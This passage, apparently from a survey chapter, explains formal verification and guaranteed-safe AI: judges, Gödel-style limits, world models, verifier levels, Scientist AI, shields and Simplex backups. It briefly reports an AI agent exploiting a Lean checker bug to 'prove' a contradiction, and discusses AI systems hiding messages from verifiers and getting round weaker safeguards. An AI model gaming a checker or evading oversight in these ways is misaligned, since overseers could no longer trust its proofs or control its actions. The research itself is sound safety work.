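Melo and colleagues' main design adds a "judge", a program that checks each output and replaces a bad one with an approved default. The judge can protect any model that halts. Computing one token takes a fixed amount of work, but an agent that repeatedly feeds its outputs back into the model may run forever and never produce a final output to check. Melo and colleagues therefore require that the system be guaranteed to halt, for example by a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

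They also suggest giving the system the utility

U(*t*, *s*) = R(*s*) − C(*t*),

where R(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, and the cost C(*t*) grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This guarantees halting only if the system really does maximise U, which is hard to prove of a trained network. A counter outside the network doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

Knowing that a program always halts makes its other properties decidable only if its inputs are also bounded. For example, suppose a program reads a number *n*, runs a second program for *n* steps, and misbehaves if the second program has stopped by then. The first program always halts, but it is safe for every *n* only if the second program never stops.

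Even a decidable question can take too long to answer. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of cases to be checked near 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion cases a second would finish 2⁸⁰ in two weeks. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned. They assume that somebody can write the judge, which for a general assistant means defining harm, and the default output has to be safe too.

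### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements without a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use the same technique to prove that no AI system can have all of the following properties:

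- It is *safe*, meaning that it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted*, meaning that people assume it is safe.
- It is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Suppose a system A judges whether programs always stop, and A always gives some answer. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "always stops", and otherwise stops at once. If A outputs "always stops", G loops forever and the answer is false. So if A is safe, it outputs something else, and G stops. People can prove that G stops, but A can't output that answer, so A is not an AGI.

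In this simple version, people don't need to trust A, because they can run G and watch it stop. The full proof uses a program, Q, that has to stop on infinitely many inputs, so people can't confirm that it always stops by running it. Q reads the text of a program P together with a record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict "P always stops", Q runs P on that same input and then outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise Q stops at once. Q therefore always stops as long as A never wrongly certifies a program. Testing can't establish that A never makes this mistake, but people who trust A already assume it. A can't certify Q, because Q would then have to output something different from its own output when it read its own text and the record of that verdict.

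The argument depends mostly on its definition of trust, which lets people assume that A never makes a false claim, a premise that A itself can't safely act on. A can truthfully output "if I never make a false claim, this program always stops", but if A then asserts that the program always stops, that assertion is false.

This doesn't make people more intelligent than A. Alice can't truthfully answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer no?", although a bystander can correctly predict that she will stay silent. If general intelligence means matching everyone else on every question, including questions about oneself, no human has it either. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that humans are superior, that their examples are worst cases, and that other definitions may suit practical uses better.

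Relaxing the definitions a little doesn't remove the conflict. For any time limit T, there is a program that people can prove, in a few lines, won't stop within T steps, while the system A needs almost T steps to reach the same conclusion. The conflict also remains for systems that state probabilities and only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If such a system always finishes its work, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system always abstains.

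However, this limit seems to matter little in practice. A has to answer "don't know" to some questions about itself, but a different trusted system can answer them. The theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving that A never takes a particular harmful action.

### Whether every safe system has a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They say malicious AI systems will very likely find a vulnerability in any system that has no proof of safety. Omohundro has also appealed to another of Gödel's results, the *completeness theorem*, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. He argues that any system that really is safe therefore has a proof of its safety.

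A *model* in this sense is any structure that satisfies the axioms, and there may be many besides the intended one. The usual axioms of arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a structure, a program that never opens the safe at any ordinary step may still open it at a step numbered by one of these extra numbers. The statement "it never opens the safe" is then true of the real program but not in every model, so it can't be proved from the axioms. The completeness theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a proof for every safe program, and Pérez-Acle's program that searches for evidence about itself is one that has no proof.

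Finite machines avoid this problem, because listing every state a machine can reach is enough to prove that it never enters a forbidden one. But for a machine with a million bits of memory, the list could have 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ entries. A proof by induction might fit on one page, but the completeness theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs, and some true properties of neural networks probably have no short proof.

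The axioms may also fail to describe the real system. Kang and Kim point out that any proof of safety needs an accurate description of that system, a sensible definition of "safe", consistent axioms, and a checker that accepts only valid proofs.

If consistent axioms prove that a program never does something, then the program never does it. If it did, it would do so after a finite number of steps, and the axioms would prove that too, which would be a contradiction. But a consistent description can still be inaccurate, and physical and biological systems are especially hard to describe accurately.

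### Whether a checker must be as complex as what it checks

If checking an AI system required a checker as complex as the system itself, people would eventually be unable to check the most capable ones. Pérez-Acle proves a version of this premise. A checker that is right about every program using up to *m* bits of memory must itself use almost *m* bits or more. Otherwise, one of those programs could contain the checker, run it on the program's own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI system would have to be a general AI system too, and need its own supervisor. Yampolskiy (2016) makes an older form of this argument in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, pointing out that every verifier needs another verifier, so confidence can keep growing but never reach certainty.

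Pérez-Acle's result applies to checkers that have to judge every program without help. A checker's job is much easier when the program comes with a proof, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from the rules, as with the certificates for neural networks. Yampolskiy mentions a computer-generated proof of 200 terabytes, which no person could read, but a computer that reads a gigabyte a second could read it in under three days.

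Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on this difference. An AI system that nobody trusts or understands can write a program and search for a proof that the program meets its specification. A small checker then tests the proof, whose validity doesn't depend on the AI system's aims. People still have to understand the specification and trust the checker, but they don't have to understand how the AI system found the proof.

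Separating the two tasks also makes the regress of verifiers less serious, though it doesn't end it. Many systems can share one checker, so researchers can put more effort into examining it, proving parts of it correct and comparing its results with those of independent checkers. But Kang and Kim report that the developers of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, recently fixed several bugs that could have made it accept invalid proofs. AI systems had helped to find the bugs, and an AI agent had exploited one of them to "prove" a contradiction. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof might therefore exploit a bug in the checker if that is easier than finding a valid proof.

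A small checker is also useless until somebody finds a proof short enough for it to check. Nobody has found such a proof for any broad safety property of a large language model. A program written by an AI system may be a better target, because the system can design the program with the proof in mind.

### What a restriction costs

Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may or may not include other safe programs. One example is eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, and rejects some safe ones.

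Crude lists of permitted programs can exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program of a very simple type with three, four or five states. A list of the programs that didn't contain the forbidden operation included no unsafe ones, but it included 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. For secrecy, a list of the programs that never published anything included 35.3% of the safe programs with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Better lists would exclude fewer safe programs, since programs this small can all be classified exactly.

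The theorems rule out a universal verifier, one that gives the right answer for every system. People can still verify particular systems, and the theorems don't determine how much generality those systems must lose. The program that doubles its results loses almost none, but a medical chatbot that can only repeat 200 approved texts loses most of what makes a chatbot useful. No theorem establishes where between these two a general assistant with strong guarantees would fall.

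## Guarantees about outcomes need a model of the world

A program that has no instruction for opening a safe provably never opens one. But if it can print text, it may print the combination, and a reader can open the safe. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the program's own actions. Whether the safe stays shut also depends on who reads the text and what they do next, which nobody can work out from the program alone.

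For the same reason, a proof about a collision-avoidance network's advice doesn't show that aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how pilots and aircraft respond. To prove anything about consequences, designers need a world model that describes those responses. The "guaranteed safe AI" framework of Dalrymple and colleagues combines such a model with a specification of which effects are acceptable and a verifier. The verifier shows that, according to the model, the system has only acceptable effects.

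### A reservoir with a guarantee

Suppose an AI system decides each day how much water to release from a reservoir that overflows at 100 units. In the world model, rivers bring in 0 to 10 units a day, and the gates release whatever the system orders, up to 12 units. Under the specification, the level must never rise above 90. The system may release any amount if the level starts the day at 80 or below, but it must release at least 10 units if the level starts higher.

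The proof is by induction again. If a day begins at 80 or below, the water rises by at most 10 units, to at most 90. If it begins between 80 and 90, at least as much water leaves as enters, so the level doesn't rise. A neural network could choose the exact amounts to release, perhaps to sell electricity when prices are high, and nobody would have to understand how it chose them. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise don't restrict how developers produce the AI system, because the guarantee comes from the verifier and the world model.

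The proof guarantees that the level never rises above 90 if the world model is right. But if a storm brings 25 units when the level is 90, the level reaches 103 even with the gates fully open, and the reservoir overflows although the proof contains no mistake.

In the framework's formal version, a world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions from past observations. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the level stays below 90 for a year. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Ideally, society would set that range by collective deliberation, for example by deciding how much flood risk downstream towns should bear.

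### Scales for world models and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, as they do for specifications. The examples below apply the scale to the reservoir.

| Level | What serves as the world model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit, only assumptions hidden in the training data and the design | The system learns from past years' records |
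| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts tomorrow's level |
| 2 | A learned model that generates theories of cause and effect, which people test against established theories | AI proposes several theories of how rain becomes inflow, and gives the standard one enough weight |
| 3 | Theories of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Hydrologists check every equation |
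| 4 | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics | A proof derives the limits on inflow from fluid mechanics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The system never orders a release of more than 12 units |

Level 5 is the safest on this scale, but it can hardly cover outcomes. An order for 12 units is the same in every world, but in some worlds the gate has rusted shut, so the order can't be carried out. One system can use different levels for different parts, with strict models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it.

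The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer checks nothing |
| 1 | Improvised tests | A developer tries a few prompts |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | OpenAI's 596 prompts for its Model Spec |
| 3 | Tests that a program fills in at random from a template | Thousands of simulated storms |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that reacts to the system's outputs | One AI system rewrites prompts until another misbehaves |
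| 5 | A search that also uses the system's internal states | A tool looks for inputs that switch particular ReLUs on |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever | Random inputs without end |
| 7 | The same, starting where failures seem most likely | Random inputs combined with gradient search |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked | A search that reports its coverage |
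| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A proof by α,β-CROWN |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The six-line table for the traffic lights |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser and also includes estimates that would become correct with unlimited computation. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, places guarantees based on such estimates at verifier levels 6 and 7 in a reply to critics (Ammann, 2025, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). A learned world model can be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues count the approach of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among their central examples and place it at level 2 for world models, or at level 4 if the model passes additional checks.

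The levels describe the type of evidence, so a proof at a high level can still give little reassurance. For example, a sound proof that a system fails at most 90% of the time reaches level 9. A level 9 proof that relies on a level 1 world model is rigorous, but it applies only to a simulator that nobody understands.

### When the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a property for *n* steps. The property then holds in the real world with probability at least

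(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A system that acts once a second takes a million steps in under 12 days and about 31.5 million in a year.

| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | Guarantee over a million steps | Guarantee over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 0.97 |

If a system takes many millions of steps a year, a model that is wrong once in a million steps leaves almost no guarantee after a year. The reservoir system acts only once a day, so the same ε would give it a guarantee of 99.96% over a year. These figures are lower limits, and the true probabilities may be much higher because many errors do no harm.

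The formula assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. Multiplying the chances of being right at each step then gives (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε limits only each step's overall chance of error, the guarantee is weaker, at 1 − *n*ε. For example, suppose the model is certain to fail once in a million steps and is equally likely to fail at any of them. Each step has a one-in-a-million chance of error, but the model has no chance of completing every step correctly, so the guarantee is 0, whereas the formula gives 0.37. For ε = 10⁻⁹ and a million steps, the weaker guarantee is still 0.999, so the distinction matters mainly when the guarantee is already weak.

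The guarantee also requires knowing ε. As with tests of a language model, showing from observations alone that ε is at most 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion observations without an error, or 95 years at one per second. Knowledge of physics can replace some of the observations, but then the guarantee also depends on that knowledge being right.

An error rate measured in the past may not hold in the future. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars. They advise designers to assume that conditions will change, because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

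A system's own choices can raise its world model's error rate even if nothing else changes. Suppose the model is wrong about one of a dam's 1,000 possible gate settings, and overestimates that setting's electricity output enough to rank it first. A system that chose a setting at random each day would encounter the error about once in 1,000 days, while one that always chose the highest predicted output would encounter it every day. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such errors "false treasures", because the predicted gains exist only in the model. An ε measured under one policy may therefore be far too low for another.

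Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period is easier to verify and has a stronger guarantee, but a hundred periods of 10,000 steps still add up to a million steps. The overall guarantee therefore improves only if the designers use the new data to make the model more accurate.

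### Limits instead of predictions

The reservoir's world model allows any inflow from 0 to 10 units instead of using a weather forecast, and the proof covers every inflow in that range. Ammann calls this *sound overapproximation* and says that a model can be accurate without being exact, for example by specifying only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme is funding research on a language for writing such models.

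Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people the same way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both easy to understand and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. The world model can instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviours. The VerticalCAS tests took a small step in this direction by checking the advice against both an average and an unhelpful pilot.

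How useful this is depends on the size of the set. The car in the earlier example needs three seconds to stop from 15 metres per second. If pedestrians in the model can run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, each could move up to 9 metres in that time. The car would have to slow down for everyone within 9 metres of its path, so it would crawl along a busy street. If people on the pavement always stay there in the model, the car can drive normally, but the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs into the road.

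People can react to a chatbot's output in nearly any way. Ammann accepts that the framework is unpromising for chatbots, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals decide. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model can block every harmful output of a neural network only if it forecasts the human social world. If so, the framework cannot provide a complete safety check for a general assistant.

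Ammann suggests a way to limit an AI system's influence on people without modelling their minds. The verifier can require a proof that the system's solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so it cannot hide a message in its choice of solution, and each response conveys at most one bit of information. A thousand responses could still carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of text. Most practical problems also have many solutions. For those, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry, which is weaker but easier to achieve.

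### A DNA synthesiser as a test case

A DNA synthesiser builds molecules to match a customer's sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They propose that synthesisers should not run without a proof of safety, but "proof of safety" could mean very different things.

| Claim | What a proof needs | What it leaves out |
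|---|---|---|
| The machine makes nothing on a given list of dangerous sequences | A comparison of strings and a model of the machine | Dangerous sequences missing from the list |
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The same | Mistakes in the list, and harm from joining approved sequences together |
| Nothing the machine makes can harm anyone | Also a model of living things and of what customers will do | Whatever the model gets wrong |

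A program can quickly check an order against either list. But a list of dangerous sequences has a problem, because each sequence has so many variants. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants with one letter changed, 4.5 million with two changed and 4.5 billion with three. Cells also read DNA in three-letter words, and 61 of these words encode only 20 building blocks of proteins, so different sequences can encode the same protein. If each building block could be encoded by three different words, a protein made of 300 building blocks could be encoded in about 10¹⁴³ ways.

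A rule can handle different DNA spellings of the same protein by translating each order into a protein before comparing it with the list. It can also reject every protein that differs from a listed one in fewer than, say, 30 places. Both steps are easy to state formally and check. But comparing strings cannot show that 30 is the right number, because that depends on which changes make a protein harmless.

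In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be proposing a proof that nothing can harm anyone. He objected that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that the proof would require quantum chemistry. He said this proposal would need a thousand years of progress. Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that the proposal had assumed an approved list, drawn up by a body such as a biosafety board, so the hardware would only have to stop a rogue AI system from making anything not on the list.

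The original paper supports Hatfield-Dodds's reading, because it also says that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans. Omohundro's version answers the objection, but only by leaving the biology to the board, whose judgement is not part of the proof. Researchers often order a sequence because nobody has made it before, and the board would have to approve each new one, which could delay a vaccine during an epidemic.

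Dalrymple and colleagues' modest version only rules out certain pathogens. In their ambitious version, an AI system verifies that the risk of a sequence being used harmfully is below a cautious limit, and also recognises sequences that are good for health. The system's world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

Ammann defends a version between these two, arguing that one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. It would be enough to pair every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, there would be 30,000 pairs to check.

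This is a good example of replacing a prediction with a cautious limit, and Ammann accepts that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. But checking pairs may not be cautious enough. HIV, for example, normally enters a cell by attaching to two different surface proteins in turn, so a check that tested whether either one alone lets the virus in could wrongly clear it. Flagging every protein that attaches to a human cell would avoid this mistake, but Ammann says this test is too broad because many useful medicines attach to cells too. The check also doesn't cover toxins or crop diseases. Ammann says the full plan, which includes preparing antibodies against each potential threat, is too hard for current capabilities.

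### Hardware that checks before it acts

Even the claim about an approved list holds only if the machine cannot bypass the check. Tegmark and Omohundro propose *provably compliant hardware*, which is hardware with a proof that it meets a formal specification. In a synthesiser, a secure chip would control the chemical supply. It would compare each order with the list, or check a proof or digital signature that came with the order, and start the machine only if the check succeeded. They call such a rule a *provable contract*. A *meta-contract* would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote before anyone could add a sequence to the list.

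Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the same idea first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to drones, factories and the processors that run AI. These processors would refuse to run any program without a proof of compliance. They don't expect the approved programs to be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI systems would turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code.

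An attacker with physical access can try to bypass the chip. Many secure chips already contain sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's cryptographic keys, which it needs to approve anything. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that some devices should also destroy dangerous materials when they detect an intrusion. They acknowledge that this gives attackers an easy way to disable a machine. They want to prove security by showing that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, which they list as an unsolved problem.

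Dalrymple and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of working out how far a physical device can depart from its mathematical description. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the values stored in the next row, and a proof that assumes memory is reliable doesn't cover such changes.

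### Objections to world models, and the replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann answers, argues that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions and not to the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed but no proof about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the computer fail. Biology and society are harder to model than a landing, because nobody has a complete set of rules for either.

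Ammann replies that a model needs limits that are true, not a complete set of rules. This works for the reservoir, and it could work for the electricity grids and supply chains that Ammann considers good applications. Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beat some human players. This shows that a crude model can be useful, but it is weak support for guarantees, because nobody has proved a limit on that model's errors, as Ammann acknowledges, and because losing a point does no harm.

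Dickson also objects that a model needs detailed data about the initial state of the world. Scientists who mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this point. Even with perfect physics, they write, nobody could determine whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells, which somebody has to infer from observations. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data.

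Whether Ammann is right depends on whether small uncertainties grow. If the reservoir's gauge may be wrong by 2 units, the system can start releasing water at a reading of 78 instead of 80, and the proof still holds. In a chaotic system, where uncertainties multiply, no such margin is enough. If they double every day, an uncertainty of one millimetre exceeds 1,000 kilometres after 30 days. Ammann therefore restricts the framework to well-understood domains where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate.

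It is harder to answer Dickson's question of how anyone could check that the machine in front of them is the machine in the proof, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device. These can show that a chip holds a secret key and runs the approved program, but not that nobody has connected a second controller to the synthesiser's pumps. Inspectors would therefore still have to examine the whole machine.

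Dickson also says that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. In a discussion of the critique, Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the framework doesn't depend on such a promise. That is true of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework. But Tegmark and Omohundro say that a system under a provable contract will be physically unable to violate it, and Dickson's criticism of that claim is fair.

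*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. This reply works for any system that cannot exploit unknown physics, and Ammann says the framework is not for systems that can. Not knowing what a new protein does in the body is a much more immediate problem than unknown physics.

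Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model replaces one problem with another, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they examined the possible dangers directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method assumes something about the world, and that using a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. Testing, for example, assumes that the tests resemble real use. Making assumptions explicit does help, because engineers can then criticise and monitor them. But it doesn't make them more likely to be true, and a proof about human biology needs far more assumptions than a test of a chatbot does.

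Monitoring a system for unexpected events is useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds added that such monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the designers really had a guarantee. But a gauge upstream of the reservoir can detect an inflow of more than 10 units and warn the operators that the proof no longer applies. The benefit depends on how much time is left to act. The operators may have hours to evacuate people, while a warning that a virus has already spread comes too late to recall it.

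Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is their weakest reply, because a dangerous system needs to predict the effects of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan a system might choose. The dangerous system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network, where nobody can audit it.

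Critics and supporters agree that AI can help with the proofs, but disagree about whether it will help enough with the models of the world before dangerous systems arrive. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find surprising consequences for experts to check. AI systems have become much better at proving theorems since that exchange, but this does not supply the measurements that the models need and nobody has made.

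### Learned models that state their uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues propose *Scientist AI*, a design that learns the world model from data and keeps track of the remaining uncertainty. One part generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the observations. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, and has no goals of its own. As a safeguard for another AI system, *Scientist AI* would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a fixed threshold.

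Each theory's weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how simple it is. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its initial weight. Suppose two theories about a new protein fit the data equally well, but the second takes three more bits to write. The first then gets a weight of 8/9 and the second 1/9. If the first puts the probability of harm at 0.001% and the second at 50%, the weighted average is 5.6%. With a threshold of 1%, the system would block the protein, whereas a system that used only the theory with the most weight would allow it.

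New data can change the decision. Suppose an experiment gives a result that was certain under the first theory but had a probability of 1% under the second. The first theory is now 800 times as probable as the second, and the estimated harm falls to about 0.06%.

This method avoids relying on a single theory, which is how Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent false treasures. But the average covers only the theories the system considers. If the protein is harmful for a reason that none of them contains, the estimate can be far too low. The estimate is also not an upper bound, so a low result doesn't prove that the protein is safe.

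Bengio and colleagues prefer this design partly because its training has a single correct solution, which the system should approach as it gets more computing power. With limited computing power, its answers are only approximate. Researchers had used the methods for generating theories only in narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown how to scale these methods up. In the short term, they plan to adapt an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate the risks of a user's request. They also require the safeguard to be at least as capable as the system it checks, because a more capable system could get round it more easily.

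Forecasts can also change what they describe. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money, causing the failure. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest having the system predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. That removes any incentive to make its predictions come true, but if people do act on a forecast, the model that produced it doesn't include its effects on them.

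*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review, concludes that a world model's safety cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone. A model of the reservoir that predicted the inflow correctly on 364 days of the year but missed the one flood would be right 99.7% of the time. Errors can enter when a system observes, remembers, predicts, evaluates plans, acts or learns from the results, and they can persist when it updates its model. If the system normally keeps the water low, its records will contain few days with high water, so training on more such records may never correct the model where an error would do the most damage.

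## Restricting a model's actions from outside

The proof about the reservoir used only a short rule and the world model, so it holds for any network that chooses the releases. The rule acts as a *shield*, a component outside the learned model that blocks or replaces actions the specification doesn't permit. Designers can prove properties of the shield, which is small enough to understand, without verifying the learned model.

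### Computing a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how a program can compute a shield from a specification and a model of the environment. The specification can be very short. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example □¬COLLIDE, which means "at every step, no collision".

Suppose a vehicle is *d* cells from a wall and its speed *v* is 0, 1 or 2. At each step it changes *v* by at most 1, then moves *v* cells towards the wall. It crashes if *d* falls below 0.

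It isn't enough to block actions that cause an immediate crash. At *d* = 2 and *v* = 1, accelerating takes the vehicle to *d* = 0 at speed 2, which is not yet a crash. But it can then slow only to speed 1, so the next step takes it to *d* = −1. The program therefore works backwards from the crashes:

1. Mark every state with *d* < 0 as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if every action available in it leads to a lost state.
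3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. Permit an action only if it leads to a state that is not lost.

The first pass through step 2 marks the state with *d* = 0 and *v* = 2. The second pass marks nothing, because from *d* = 1 and *v* = 2 the vehicle can slow to speed 1, reach *d* = 0 and then stop. If the top speed were 3, the second pass would mark *d* = 2 and *v* = 3, because even if the vehicle brakes there, it reaches *d* = 0 at speed 2.

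| Distance to the wall | Speeds the shield permits for the next move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1 or 2 |

Every state that is not lost has at least one permitted action, and that action leads to another state that is not lost. By induction, a vehicle that starts in such a state never crashes, whatever the model requests. The shield also interferes only when necessary, because every action it blocks would make a crash certain. Alshiekh and colleagues prove both properties for shields in general.

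In most problems, the surroundings also affect what happens. The calculation then becomes a game between the system and its surroundings, and a state is lost if the surroundings can force a violation whatever the system does. One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states.

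A shield based on a cautious model of the surroundings can end up permitting very few actions. If the model assumed that the vehicle's brakes could fail at any step, the shield could not guarantee safety in any state where the vehicle is moving, so it would permit only standing still. Each added measurement also multiplies the number of states, so designers have to leave out measurements that don't matter for safety.

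A shield can go before the model, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces only unsafe actions. The second arrangement works with a model that is already trained. It can also protect a model during training, but then the shield has to stay in place afterwards. For example, if the model receives the reward for the safe action that replaced its own choice, it never learns to avoid the unsafe one.

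### A trusted backup

The older *Simplex architecture* doesn't require computing every lost state. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller with no guarantee, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre: the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

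For the vehicle, the backup could brake at every step. The monitor lets the model act only if the backup could still stop the vehicle in time afterwards. With ideal brakes, this permits the same actions as the shield. But if the backup needs one step to react, during which the speed stays the same, it can stop the vehicle from speed 2 only if *d* is at least 3. The vehicle may then move at speed 2 only from at least 5 cells away, instead of 3. A proof about one simple controller is easier than solving the whole game, but a less capable backup has to take over sooner.

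In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural controller, and retrains that controller so that it needs the backup less. The paper tests this on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas.

The backup doesn't need a proof if the monitor tests its plan every time. For example, before the vehicle accelerates from *d* = 3 and *v* = 1, the monitor calculates what the backup would do next. It finds that braking twice stops the vehicle at the wall, so it saves that plan and allows the acceleration. If it found no safe plan, it would reject the acceleration and have the vehicle follow the last saved plan. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that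 such checks keep a system safe even if both controllers are unverified. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes give unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collide.

### Leaving the operating domain

A shield's proof holds only while the surroundings behave as its model allows. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the calculation treats any other behaviour by the surroundings as a win for the system and places no requirement on the shield from then on. Another component therefore has to check whether the system is still in its *operating domain*, the stated conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a learned controller should have authority only while the assumptions behind its guarantee hold.

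The vehicle is assumed to slow by 1 each time it brakes, so a monitor can compare its expected and measured speeds at every step. If the brakes fail once at *d* = 10 and *v* = 2, the vehicle is still 8 cells from the wall when the monitor detects the failure, with room to try again. If they fail at *d* = 2 and the same speed, the vehicle is already in the lost state by then. Near the edge of the safe region, the monitor therefore has to detect causes of failure, such as ice on the road, before they affect braking. The response must also work outside the domain. Braking harder, for example, may not help on ice.

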